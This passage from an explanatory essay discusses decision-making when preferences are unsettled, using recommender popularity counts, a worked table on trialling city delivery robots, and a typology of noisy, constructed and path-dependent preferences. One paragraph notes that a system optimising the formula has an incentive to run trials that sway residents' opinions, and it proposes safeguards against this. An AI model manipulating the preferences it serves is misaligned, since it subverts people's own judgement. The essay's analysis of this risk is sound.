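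Hiding counts permanently would deprive people of useful information, since a popular restaurant is often better. A website could ask for a private rating first and reveal the count afterwards. In *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity*, Dunivin and Smaldino (2025) suggest giving popularity less weight in search rankings, adding some randomness, and letting users set the weights. Their essay does not test these ideas, but earlier experiments found that the order of a list can affect which items succeed. Randomness would also help a system learn by letting it compare how the same item does in different positions.

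### Choices people can undo

When a system can't predict what people will want, it can favour actions that people can reverse. Suppose a permanent network of delivery robots is worth +10 to the city if residents come to support it and −10 if they come to oppose it. A one-year trial subtracts 2 in either case, and the city makes the network permanent only if residents support it at the end.

| Chance that residents will support robots | Build now | Trial first | Do nothing |
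|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The trial is the best option when the chance of support is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the city is confident enough to decide immediately, and the trial isn't worth its cost.

A trial can also change opinion. If having robots on the streets raises the chance of support from 50% to 80%, the trial's value in this calculation rises from 3 to 6, so a system that relied on the formula would have an incentive to run trials that win people over. The city can limit this by choosing the trial districts at random, asking residents elsewhere as well, and setting an end date in advance, so that keeping the robots requires a new decision. Yudkowsky's demand for stronger agreement before bringing something about makes the most sense for choices that allow no real trial, such as where to build a railway tunnel.

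The best approach depends on why the preference is unsettled.

| Kind of preference | What a system can do | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Ask again, average the answers and act when asking costs more than it gains | Errors that all push in the same direction |
| Constructed | Offer varied examples and explanations, allow discussion, and treat early answers as tentative | Which explanation counts as neutral |
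| Path-dependent | Collect private judgements first, agree on rules for deciding, and prefer reversible steps | Which outcome people will come to support |

One issue can belong in more than one row. Residents who don't understand the land tax need an explanation before their answers mean much. Once they understand it, their opinions may start to depend on what their neighbours think, so the city should collect those opinions privately before publishing a running total.
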